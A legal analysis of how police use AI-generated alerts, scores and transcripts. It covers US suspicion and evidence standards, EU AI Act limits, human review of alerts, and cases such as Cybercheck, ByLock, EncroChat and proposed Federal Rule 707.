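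As with transcripts, the jail should report results separately for each language, dialect and type of caller. Imagine a million innocent calls, of which 900,000 are in English and 100,000 in Spanish. If the software flags 0.8% of the English calls and 2.8% of the Spanish ones, its overall false-alarm rate is 1%. But Spanish speakers make 10% of the calls and account for 28% of the false alerts. The jail should also report each group's base rate and precision, because two groups can have the same false-alarm rate and very different precision.

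Finally, the test needs an outcome that doesn't depend on police attention. For call monitoring, this can be the blind listeners' verdict on the recording. For a score meant to predict who will be shot, hospital records of gunshot injuries are much better than arrests, since people with bullet wounds usually go to hospital whether or not police were watching them. A score meant to predict who will shoot someone is harder to test, because police have to identify the shooter before the prediction can be checked. Investigators in the test cases should not see the scores until they have finished, because a high score could influence whom they identify as the shooter and make the prediction look right.

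## Decide whether an AI lead justifies a stop, search or arrest

Suppose B tells A on a tapped call, "Bring the bag on Friday, and don't tell her." The software flags B as probably involved in the robbery, with 87% confidence. A detective can listen to the call and check other lawfully held records without further reason. But if police stop, search or arrest B, they may have to justify it to a court.

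American courts use two main standards. Reasonable suspicion, from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), requires an officer to be able to state specific facts that point to a particular person. Probable cause, which police also need for a wiretap, is the higher standard. The Supreme Court has refused to turn either into a percentage. When a law professor surveyed federal judges in the early 1980s, their answers averaged roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion and 45% for probable cause. Those figures aren't binding, but they give a rough idea of the scale.

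| What police want to do | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| Knock on B's door and ask questions | Nothing, and B may refuse to answer |
| Stop B briefly | Reasonable suspicion that B is involved in a crime |
| Pat B down for weapons during a stop | Reasonable suspicion that B is armed and dangerous |
| Arrest B in public | Probable cause to believe that B committed a crime |
| Search B's home | A warrant, based on probable cause to believe that evidence is there |

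Police have to meet the standard for each step separately. Strong evidence that B took part in the robbery doesn't show that the bag is in B's flat.

### How courts weigh a tip

The closest precedents for an AI alert are cases about informants. In those cases, judges ask how reliable the informant has been, how the informant got the information, and what police confirmed for themselves.

In Illinois v. Gates (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. The letter predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north by car the next morning. The Supreme Court found probable cause. It told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, so good corroboration can make up for an unknown source.

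In Alabama v. White (1990), an anonymous caller said that a woman would leave a certain apartment at a certain time and drive to a named motel with cocaine. Police watched her drive most of the way there. The Supreme Court held that this was just enough for a stop, because someone who could predict her movements probably had inside information.

In Florida v. J.L. (2000), a caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police searched a young man there who fitted the description and found a gun. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because the description, though accurate, did not show that the caller knew anything about a gun.

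Prosecutors may prefer to compare software with a drug-sniffing dog. In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Court held that a dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, which the defence may challenge. But a dog trainer can check whether an alert is correct because he knows which boxes contain drugs, while people can disagree about what B meant by "the bag". The comparison also fails if the company tested its software only on calls quite unlike B's.

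### The same tests applied to B

The 87% is the software's own estimate, so it is like an informant saying he is fairly sure. The equivalent of an informant's track record would be precision, the share of similar alerts on similar wiretaps that proved correct. If that share were only 9%, as in the earlier example of a prison archive, the alert would fall well short of either standard on the judges' figures. The share might be much higher on a wiretap with many incriminating calls.

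The alert's big advantage over an anonymous letter is that police can check its basis. If the detective plays the recording and hears B continue, "Nobody's ever thrown her a surprise party," the alert is worthless. If B instead continues, "and my half of the till money had better be in it", the recording alone gives police strong grounds for suspicion. A risk score built from hundreds of links is much harder to check this way, because there may be no single passage to play.

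Police could most easily fool themselves when they corroborate a lead. They might confirm that B is A's cousin, lives at the address on file and drives to A's flat on Friday. As in *J.L.*, this shows that they have the right person, not that the person committed a crime. Even the correct prediction about Friday is weak support. The caller in *White* seemed to have inside knowledge, but the software could predict B's journey because B had mentioned it on the phone.

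B's relationship with A doesn't fill the gap either. In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, and also searched a customer. The Supreme Court held that merely being near someone whom police suspect does not create probable cause. An officer would need to add something that connects B with the robbery:

| New fact | What it adds | What it might justify |
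|---|---|---|
| A camera shows B's car outside the shop just before the robbery | It places the car there, though B may shop there | Perhaps a stop |
| D picks B out of a properly run line-up as the driver | An eyewitness connects B with the crime | Probably an arrest |
| B tries to sell goods stolen from the shop | B has the proceeds, whatever the software concluded | An arrest, and a search of places where police have reason to expect the rest |
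| Another AI summary of the same call also names B | Almost nothing | Nothing further |

The officer must also weigh facts in B's favour. If B's employer has footage of B at work during the robbery, an alert with a high confidence score can't outweigh it.

Under United States v. Hensley (1985), an officer may stop someone because of another department's bulletin without knowing the facts behind it, but whoever issued the bulletin must have had reasonable suspicion. A bulletin that only repeats an AI alert therefore has no more support than the alert itself.

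### Why a second output adds little

Suppose B's links to A put the chance that B took part at 3%, and an alert like this one is ten times as likely if B took part as if B didn't. The alert raises the chance to about 24%. The detective then gives the same transcript to a second AI model, which agrees. If the detective counts this as new evidence of equal strength, the detective's estimate rises to about 76%. That moves B from below the judges' average for reasonable suspicion to well above their average for probable cause, although police have learned nothing new about the robbery.

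If the transcript has "I did" where B said "I didn't", both models will probably make the same mistake. If the second model always agrees with the first, its agreement leaves the chance that B took part at 24%. A camera image of B's car outside the shop doesn't depend on the transcript, so an image ten times as likely when B took part as when B didn't would raise the chance to 76%.

A supervisor can therefore ask whether the new evidence would still point to B if the first piece were wrong. A person who listens to the recording can find errors in the transcript, but may not be able to tell what B meant.

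### Can a statistic be individual suspicion?

Suppose careful tests show that 60% of the homes a program picks out contain illegal guns, but nobody can explain how it picks them. Legal scholars disagree about whether a judge should issue a warrant to search the next home it picks.

Jane Bambauer, in *Hassle* (2015), argued that courts put too much weight on whether suspicion is specific to the individual. All suspicion relies on generalisations, including an officer's belief that people who run from police have something to hide. She wanted courts to look at how often a method finds evidence and how many innocent people it exposes to stops and searches. By those measures, a tested program could be better than an officer's intuition, which hardly anyone measures.

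Kiel Brennan-Marquez answered in *Plausible Cause* (2017) that police should have to explain why the facts suggest a crime, however high the probability, because a judge can't examine a bare number for bad reasoning or unacceptable assumptions. Michael Rich took a position between them in 2016. He would let a prediction count towards suspicion but not replace an officer's judgement, since the program may lack facts that the officer can see.

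Andrew Ferguson warned in 2015 that police who can search years of anyone's records could meet the reasonable suspicion standard too easily, because they will usually find something that looks odd. Courts developed that standard for officers who knew little about the strangers they watched.

The dispute depends partly on whether inaccuracy is the only thing wrong with stopping people because of a group they belong to. If it is, better tests could solve the problem. But suppose 60% of the young men on one street carried illegal knives. Many people would still object to searching all of them, because the figure reflects what their neighbours do. B's remark about the till money is something B did, so an alert based on such a remark is much more plausibly individual suspicion than a score based on B's age, address and cousin.

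The Supreme Court has let police rely on some generalisations to justify a stop. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), a deputy checked a truck's number plate, learned that the state had revoked the owner's driving licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. Eight justices upheld the stop because the owner was probably the driver. They added that other facts could remove the suspicion, such as the driver clearly being a different age from the owner. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that the decision would lead to stops based on demographic profiles.

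The same concern arose in immigration cases. Courthouse News Service, reporting on Border Patrol stops in California, noted that under appeal court precedent there, Hispanic appearance alone doesn't justify a stop. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended a judge's limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, agreed that ethnicity alone isn't enough. But he counted it as one relevant factor, along with people's work, the places where they gathered, and an estimate that about a tenth of the area's population was in the country illegally.

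### A map and a financial pattern

In two recent American cases, officers acted on computer-generated leads that they could not, or did not need to, fully explain. Neither lead is known to have come from posts or calls, so the cases can't show how accurately software reads conversations.

In October 2025 immigration officers in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. An officer testified that the raid followed a lead from ELITE, a tool that Palantir made for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tool maps possible deportation targets and shows a dossier on each, with a score for how confident it is in the person's address, according to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the officer didn't know what data the tool's recommendations were based on.

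Testimony in the case described ELITE's leads as generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The tool's "immigration nexus" label could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. Officers had followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. *Glover* might support a brief stop on those facts if the list was reliable. But to arrest someone without a warrant, immigration officers also need reason to believe that the person will probably escape before they can get one, and a map doesn't show how likely that is.

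In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to assess that risk individually before each warrantless arrest in Oregon. The order does not ban ELITE. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. International Business Times UK reports that Palantir calls itself "a data processor" with no active role in what its customers do with their data. If that is right, the officer has to justify the lead, and this officer could not say what the lead was based on.

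The other case began with bank records or similar data. Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity and tell local police whom to pull over, even when nobody suspects the driver of a particular crime, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. In Montana, police stopped one such driver over an obstructed number plate and charged him with driving under the influence. Cushing and Masnick's *Predictive policing* quotes an agent's explanation that the driver's finances showed patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

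Under Whren v. United States (1996), a real traffic offence makes a stop lawful whatever the officer's motive. If the plate was obstructed, a court may never have to decide whether the financial pattern was enough to justify the stop. The suspicion standards therefore give drivers little protection when police use software to choose whom to watch and then wait for a traffic offence. Police can also more easily hide where the lead came from.

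### When a post leads to detention

Officials need even less justification to revoke a visa, because the statute lets the secretary of state do so at any time, at his discretion. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts. But the best evidence about what followed mostly describes work by human analysts rather than AI.

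*Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the government picked student protesters. A team at ICE's investigations branch received more than 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. Analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people, and the government referred 10 to 50 of them to the State Department. One was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an opinion piece in her university's newspaper. In their report on her, the analysts found no criminal history. They attached the article and a Canary Mission post, and connected her article with a group the university had suspended over signs showing weapons, although they couldn't find pictures of those signs. Agents detained her for about six weeks.

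Posts alone could be enough for the government to revoke a visa. In October 2025 the State Department announced that it had revoked the visas of six people over comments about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In August 2026 the California court held that the laws on revocation and deportation are unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech. That limit comes from the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and it applies whether software or a person found the post.

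In 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her replied with a violent joke in a school chat. Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' messages, flagged the joke, and the alert led police to arrest her the same day. She spent the night in a cell, the Associated Press reported in 2025. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which was meant to help staff step in before the police became involved. The message did contain violent words, but the adults who acted on the alert should have read the rest of the conversation before anyone made an arrest.

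### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or movements. Wiggin, a British law firm, cites an official example of a system that would probably be illegal, which predicts crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

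The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that any other element must be real, substantial and meaningful, so police can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, and the whole Act excludes systems used only for national security.

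Scoring B's risk of committing future robberies from B's age, address and links to A would probably be illegal. B's calls to A are verifiable facts, but a call between cousins isn't directly linked to a robbery. If a camera had recorded B at the shop, software could help a detective assess B's part in the crime. An alert about a robbery that has already happened may fall outside the ban, since the European Commission describes risk assessment as forward-looking. A separate ban on social scoring may not help B, because the Commission says it doesn't cover police scoring based on relevant data if the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate.

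Many police systems outside the ban count as *high-risk*, including those that profile people during an investigation. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can understand their limits and override them. Police must assign trained people to oversee them. But Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not all law enforcement AI is high-risk, so these duties may not apply to a tool that only transcribes calls, even though every later step depends on it.

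The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems, which matters for those already in use when the duties begin. A police force that buys software before December 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements, unless the maker significantly changes the software's design.

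Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay doesn't affect the ban. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it began to apply, nobody had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

An older law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, also limits what police may do with a result. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country may make an exception by law, but it must provide safeguards, at least a right to human intervention. The article also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions.

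Article 11 may still apply when an officer presses "approve". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a similar rule in general data protection law, so its effect on police remains uncertain. But if officers nearly always stop the people whom software ranks highest, B's lawyer could argue that the ranking was effectively the decision.

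### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Human reviewers sometimes reject most of what an automated system flags. EU countries automatically compare airline passengers' records with police databases and risk criteria, and officers check each match. In a 2022 judgment, the Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on review, to be false matches. The Associated Press found that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts from Gaggle over ten months.

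Officers did less well when they had to decide quickly in the street. Researchers from the University of Essex watched six trials of live facial recognition by London police and published the results in 2019. The software produced 42 matches with people on a watchlist. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. The officers' checks removed many false matches, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were still the wrong person.

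Officers can also keep deferring to a program despite clear warning signs. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. Probation officers were supposed to apply their own judgement throughout, but it took an outside investigation to expose the scale of the program's problems. The investigation found that OxRec relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The justice ministry then told the service to fix the program or stop using it.

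Experiments suggest that people follow AI advice selectively. In a 2023 study, Friso Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system in invented cases. The officers were more likely to trust and follow a recommendation that matched their own first judgement, and explaining the recommendation made no difference. Also in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human adviser. In one of their three experiments, people were more likely to follow negative advice when it concerned someone from an ethnic minority, but this pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants.

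If that holds for real investigations, detectives who review AI leads will catch the errors that surprise them but miss those that confirm their suspicions. A detective who already suspects B because of A is therefore a poor choice to check an alert about B.

The student visa cases show that a high rejection rate can mislead. Analysts took no further action on about 95% of the names they received, but reviewers were checking whether someone had protested or posted, when the law required them to ask whether that was a lawful reason to act. A judge in an earlier case about the same programme found that hardly anyone had asked whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. He called the process "essentially frictionless" and said that officials almost universally approved the names that analysts passed up. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California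 records that 25 to 30% of referrals involving visa holders did not lead to revocation, some because the State Department wanted more information.

None of these studies measured how detectives respond to alerts from wiretaps or interview transcripts, but an agency can test this itself. Before showing reviewers the alert, it can give them the recording and ask them to write down what crime it suggests and which facts support or contradict that conclusion. If reviewers often change their conclusions after seeing the alert's score, a supervisor should find out why before anyone approaches B.

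## Test the output as evidence in court

Suppose prosecutors charge B with driving A to the robbery. They could offer the jury the recording of B's call to A, a software transcript or summary of that call, or a chart that lists B as a member of A's crew. Jurors can hear what B said in the recording, but the transcript or summary gives them the software's interpretation of it, and the chart lists B as a crew member even though nobody on the call said so.

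An American judge may apply up to five tests to each item:

- **Authenticity.** The prosecutor must show that the item is what the prosecutor claims it is. The standard is low: a reasonable jury only has to be able to reach that conclusion.
- **Relevance.** The item must make a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A judge may still exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.
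- **Hearsay.** Prosecutors generally can't use a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true, unless an exception applies.
- **Confrontation.** The Sixth Amendment lets defendants cross-examine the witnesses against them. Under Crawford v. Washington (2004), this right covers "testimonial" statements, such as a witness's account of a past crime to a detective.
- **Expert reliability.** Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court told judges what to consider. Mikros lists the factors as testability, peer review, the error rate, standards for using the method, and acceptance by specialists. Some state courts look mainly at acceptance.

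### The original recording or post

The recording of B's call should be easy to admit as evidence. An officer can explain how the wiretap worked, and someone who knows B can identify the voice. B's own words don't count as hearsay when prosecutors use them against B, and A's half of the conversation usually comes in as context. Two cousins chatting aren't giving testimony, so the right to confront witnesses doesn't exclude the call. An expert has to interpret the call only if the speakers use code.

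Interviews are different because D's account to the detective is testimonial, so prosecutors who want to use it against B generally have to call D as a witness. They would also need A to testify before using A's "I guess so, yeah" to prove that B drove. At a joint trial where A doesn't testify, Bruton v. United States (1968) generally bars prosecutors from even playing a confession in which A names B, because jurors may be unable to ignore it when deciding whether B is guilty.

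The main difficulty with a post is proving who wrote it. In United States v. Vayner (2014), prosecutors offered a page from a Russian social network with the defendant's name, photograph and some details of his life. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he created the page.

Even a supposed original may have passed through several programs. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes a drug trafficking case, United States v. Gogic (2025). Prosecutors offered messages that European police had intercepted on Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. The defence argued that officers had used software, and possibly AI, to decrypt and organise the messages, and that someone had modified the files several times. The prosecutors had a general certificate that the files came from a police storage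 device, but acknowledged they didn't know how the capture or decryption worked. The judge refused to admit the messages without better evidence that they were accurate.

### The transcript or summary

To prove what someone said on a recording, prosecutors normally have to produce the recording itself. Judges often let jurors read a transcript while they listen, but tell them that the audio is the evidence. The wrong word in the transcript of Smith's interrogation did no lasting harm because the judge played the recording. Jurors can't check a transcript against the recording if the audio is very poor or in a language they don't know.

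Software output usually isn't hearsay, because under the federal rules only a person can make a "statement". In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a pin that Google Earth had placed on a map automatically. The reasoning works well for a pin, but less well for a sentence such as "B agreed to drive A to the shop", which interprets a conversation. B's lawyer could ask a detective who wrote that sentence to explain it, but a detective who only printed it may not be able to.

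Translation raises the same problem. In United States v. Charles (2013), a federal appeals court held that a defendant had the right to cross-examine the interpreter whose English version of her answers the government had used. A translation program can't testify, so prosecutors should call a human interpreter.

A summary may also change each time someone asks for it. In a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. B's lawyer should therefore ask for every version of a summary and the instructions that produced it.

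### The inferred link or score

The chart is the weakest of the three items, although it may pass some of the tests more easily. Prosecutors can authenticate it by showing that the software produced it, and the hearsay rule may not apply because no person made the claim. B's lawyer can ask D how dark it was and where D was standing, but has nobody to question about the chart's claim, because nobody saw B join a crew.

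The company may also keep its method secret, and the chart may repeat what police already assumed, as Cristian Diaz Ortiz's gang score did. Jurors who hear that software linked B to the robbery may not realise that the link began with a detective's suspicion.

Even a program with a good record may be right for the wrong reason. An article quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes an image program that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background. A program that identifies gang members could similarly learn to flag people whom police stop often.

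A risk score faces a further obstacle because prosecutors generally can't use evidence of someone's character to show that they acted in character on a particular occasion. A score that rates B as similar to people who commit robberies comes very close to that. An expert who explains the chart also can't simply repeat an absent officer's notes. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not pass on another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), writes that most lower courts seem to think the expert can't rely on such statements at all.

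These protections apply mainly at trial. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't cover warrant applications, bail hearings or sentencing. A score that a jury never sees could still help keep B in jail before trial or lengthen B's sentence.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, software from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, brought this kind of inference into murder cases. Adam Mosher founded the company, and hundreds of American police agencies used the software. The company said Cybercheck searched openly available data online and built a "cyber profile" of a person from traces such as email addresses and social media accounts. It claimed the software could then work out where the person's devices had been from their contact with nearby wireless equipment.

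Cybercheck's reports looked very precise. In 2021 police in Midland County, Texas, were investigating the murder of a woman whose burned body had turned up in a roadside field. Cybercheck reported, with "97.25 percent accuracy", that a suspect's cyber profile had contacted a wireless printer near the scene on the day her body was found. If the software worked, police could place a suspect at a crime scene without the warrant that Carpenter requires for a phone company's location records.

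In Akron, Ohio, prosecutors used Cybercheck in several murder cases, and Mosher testified as an expert. Defence lawyer Donald Malarcik and his colleagues demanded Cybercheck's code and algorithm. In April 2024, in a fatal robbery case, they accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and making false claims about where and when police had used the technology. In another Akron murder case, according to the defence, Cybercheck first placed the defendant near the scene on the wrong date, then issued a second report that was identical except for the date.

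Specialists also doubted that the data existed. Routers and printers don't normally publish a list of the phones that pass by. The defence couldn't rerun the analysis either, because the company didn't keep the underlying data. Mosher did not respond to reporters' detailed questions about the allegations, and the company declined to comment because of the court proceedings.

In Boulder County, Colorado, prosecutors planned to use Cybercheck in a case about child sexual abuse images. Mosher told the court that he had testified as an expert in two such cases in Canada. The defence lawyer, Eric Zale, hired private investigators to check Mosher's background, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

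Judges began to exclude the evidence in 2023. A New York judge found that prosecutors had not shown that the software was reliable or widely accepted. An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck report after Mosher refused to disclose the method. Prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence from multiple cases after the defence challenged it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybercheck*.

Police could still rely on Cybercheck before trial. In *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) reported that New York State Police had cited it in a 2023 criminal complaint accusing Edward Holley of murdering Megan McDonald. She died in 2003, when hardly any phones could connect to Wi-Fi, so the software's usual method seems unlikely to have worked. Messages between a state police investigator and Mosher showed that both knew county prosecutors had concerns about the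 evidence.

These cases don't establish that anyone invented the results, and the accusations against Mosher are unproven. But prosecutors have to show that their evidence is reliable, so a judge could exclude it without finding fraud. The ordinary rules of evidence worked when the defence had the time and money to investigate, but they didn't help defendants whose lawyers accepted the reports.

### When using an app counted as membership

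Turkish courts were similarly quick to infer guilt from data, without any AI. The government blamed the attempted coup of July 2016 on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from the servers of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and the authorities identified about 100,000 users. Courts reasoned that only members of Gülen's network used the app, so using it was enough to prove membership in an armed terrorist organisation.

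A court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, on this basis in 2017 and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. The app was the decisive evidence, though the court also cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association.

In September 2023, in Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that his conviction violated the ban on punishment without law. Under Turkish law, the crime required a person to take part in the organisation knowingly and willingly. The Turkish courts had treated use of the app as near-automatic proof of both, which made it almost impossible for a user to show innocence. The dissenters thought the problem lay in how the courts had weighed the evidence, not in how they had defined the crime.

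The Grand Chamber also found the trial unfair, by 16 votes to 1. The Turkish courts had not given Yalçınkaya the raw data about him or dealt properly with his request for an independent examination. There was good reason to examine the data, since Turkish prosecutors had acknowledged in December 2017 that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's servers only because other apps redirected them.

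The European court can find a violation but can't overturn a national conviction. In September 2024 a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. About 8,500 similar applications were waiting when the European court ruled in his case. In Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye (2025), it found the same violations for 239 more applicants.

The judgment doesn't bind American courts, but B's lawyer could still use its reasoning there. Prosecutors have to prove what B knew and intended, and B's contact with A doesn't prove either.

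### Leads that the defence never learns about

In *parallel construction*, police build a second account of how they found evidence to hide the original source. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts, and told agents to leave the unit out of their reports and testimony. Agents might ask local police to watch for a particular truck and find their own reason to stop it, so that the official account began with the traffic stop.

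Suppose software flags B's wiretapped call and police then pull B over for a broken light. They find stolen goods in the car, and their report gives the light as the only reason for the stop. B's lawyer can't ask how often such alerts are wrong, whether the wiretap was lawful or whether the software flagged someone else first, because the lawyer doesn't know there was an alert.

Police already do this with AI leads. In the AI-prompted traffic stops that Laperruque reviewed, the real reason for the stops came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. He also quotes a Chicago police training slide about facial recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

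Police can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant. Courts also admit evidence that police found through an independent source, even if they first found it unlawfully. But a judge can't decide whether the source was independent without knowing how police first found the evidence.

Under Brady v. Maryland (1963), American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. This includes evidence that only the police have. A ranking that put another driver above B would favour B, and so would a test showing that most of the software's alerts are false. But undisclosed evidence is "material" only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result, and prosecutors are the first to judge this. In United States v. Ruiz (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a defendant pleads guilty,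 prosecutors don't have to disclose information that undermines their witnesses.

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 also gives the defence access to material including the defendant's own recorded statements, items material to preparing the defence and reports on expert testimony. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a facial recognition search that had led police to the defendant. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision, but the argument for disclosure applies equally to an alert that led police to B, because the defence can't properly investigate an identification without knowing how the investigation began.

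### Unlawful intercepts and the British ban

The Wiretap Act bars courts from admitting the contents of an unlawfully intercepted phone call, or any evidence derived from it. A chart that software built from such a call should therefore be excluded too. Even if the intercept was lawful, prosecutors who want to use it must give the defence the wiretap order and the application at least ten days before the trial or hearing. If B claims that evidence came from an unlawful intercept, another statute requires the government to confirm or deny the claim. B's lawyer can use this to ask about a hidden lead, although courts usually want some basis for the claim.

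These protections have large gaps. The Act's exclusion rule covers phone calls and spoken conversations but not texts or emails. To exclude those, B would normally have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and show that police violated B's own rights. Even then, a judge may admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a faulty warrant. Some breaches of the Wiretap Act also don't lead to exclusion. In United States v. Donovan (1977), the Supreme Court held that the government violated the Act by failing to name some of the people it expected to intercept, but that the evidence did not have to be excluded.

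The United Kingdom keeps most intercept material out of court even when police obtained it lawfully. In legal proceedings, section 56 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids evidence, questions or disclosures that would reveal what an interception picked up or suggest that one took place. Recorded prison calls are among the exceptions. The ban protects interception methods and spares agencies from preparing huge archives for trial.

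British police may use a tapped call to find other evidence, but the jury will hear only about that other evidence. Prosecutors must still consider whether the hidden material makes the trial unfair. In exceptional cases a judge may see it and direct prosecutors to admit a fact, but the defence can't examine the call. If software misread the call, the prosecutor may be the only person in the case with a chance to notice.

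### EncroChat

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with criminals. In 2020 French police infected the phones with software that copied messages from users in 122 countries, and kept the technical details secret as a matter of national defence. In 2021 England's Court of Appeal held that the British ban on using intercepted messages as evidence did not apply, because the software had copied the messages from storage on the phones rather than in transit.

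German police received data on users in Germany, and a Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this was lawful. In April 2024 the EU court held that a German prosecutor could request evidence France already possessed without first going to a judge, if German law would allow the same in a similar domestic case. It also held that the secrecy of the French method did not make the request unlawful.

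But the Court also said that a national court must disregard the evidence at the later trial if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a "preponderant influence" on the findings of fact. If the only evidence that B drove A was a score from a secret program, B would have a strong argument for excluding it. The rule would help B much less if prosecutors also had an eyewitness, since the score might then not be decisive. German courts have generally continued to admit EncroChat messages.

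### Proposed Federal Rule 707

American evidence rules have a gap for AI output presented without an expert witness. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The officer isn't giving an expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, and the software isn't a person, so the hearsay rule doesn't either.

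In United States v. Gafford (2025), a woman had mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to the home of a man accused of stealing mail. A federal appeals court accepted her evidence although she couldn't explain how the device worked. She had first tested it by mailing it to her brother, which is a reasonable check on a tracker. An officer can't as easily check a program that infers gang membership.

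The Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a new Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule would have applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. A judge could have admitted such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule would have exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

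Of the 59 public comments, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad and "simple" too vague. Some feared the rule would encourage prosecutors to offer AI output without an expert. The committee's staff replied that prosecutors can already do this, and that the rule would add a test. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert every time. It said prosecutors often call officers who used a tool the way they were trained to but don't know how it works.

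The Justice Department argued that the rule was premature and that existing rules were enough. The Cybercheck cases partly support that argument, because Mosher testified as an expert and judges excluded his evidence under existing law. But if an officer had presented the same report without Mosher's testimony, the judges would have had a weaker basis for demanding proof that the report was reliable.

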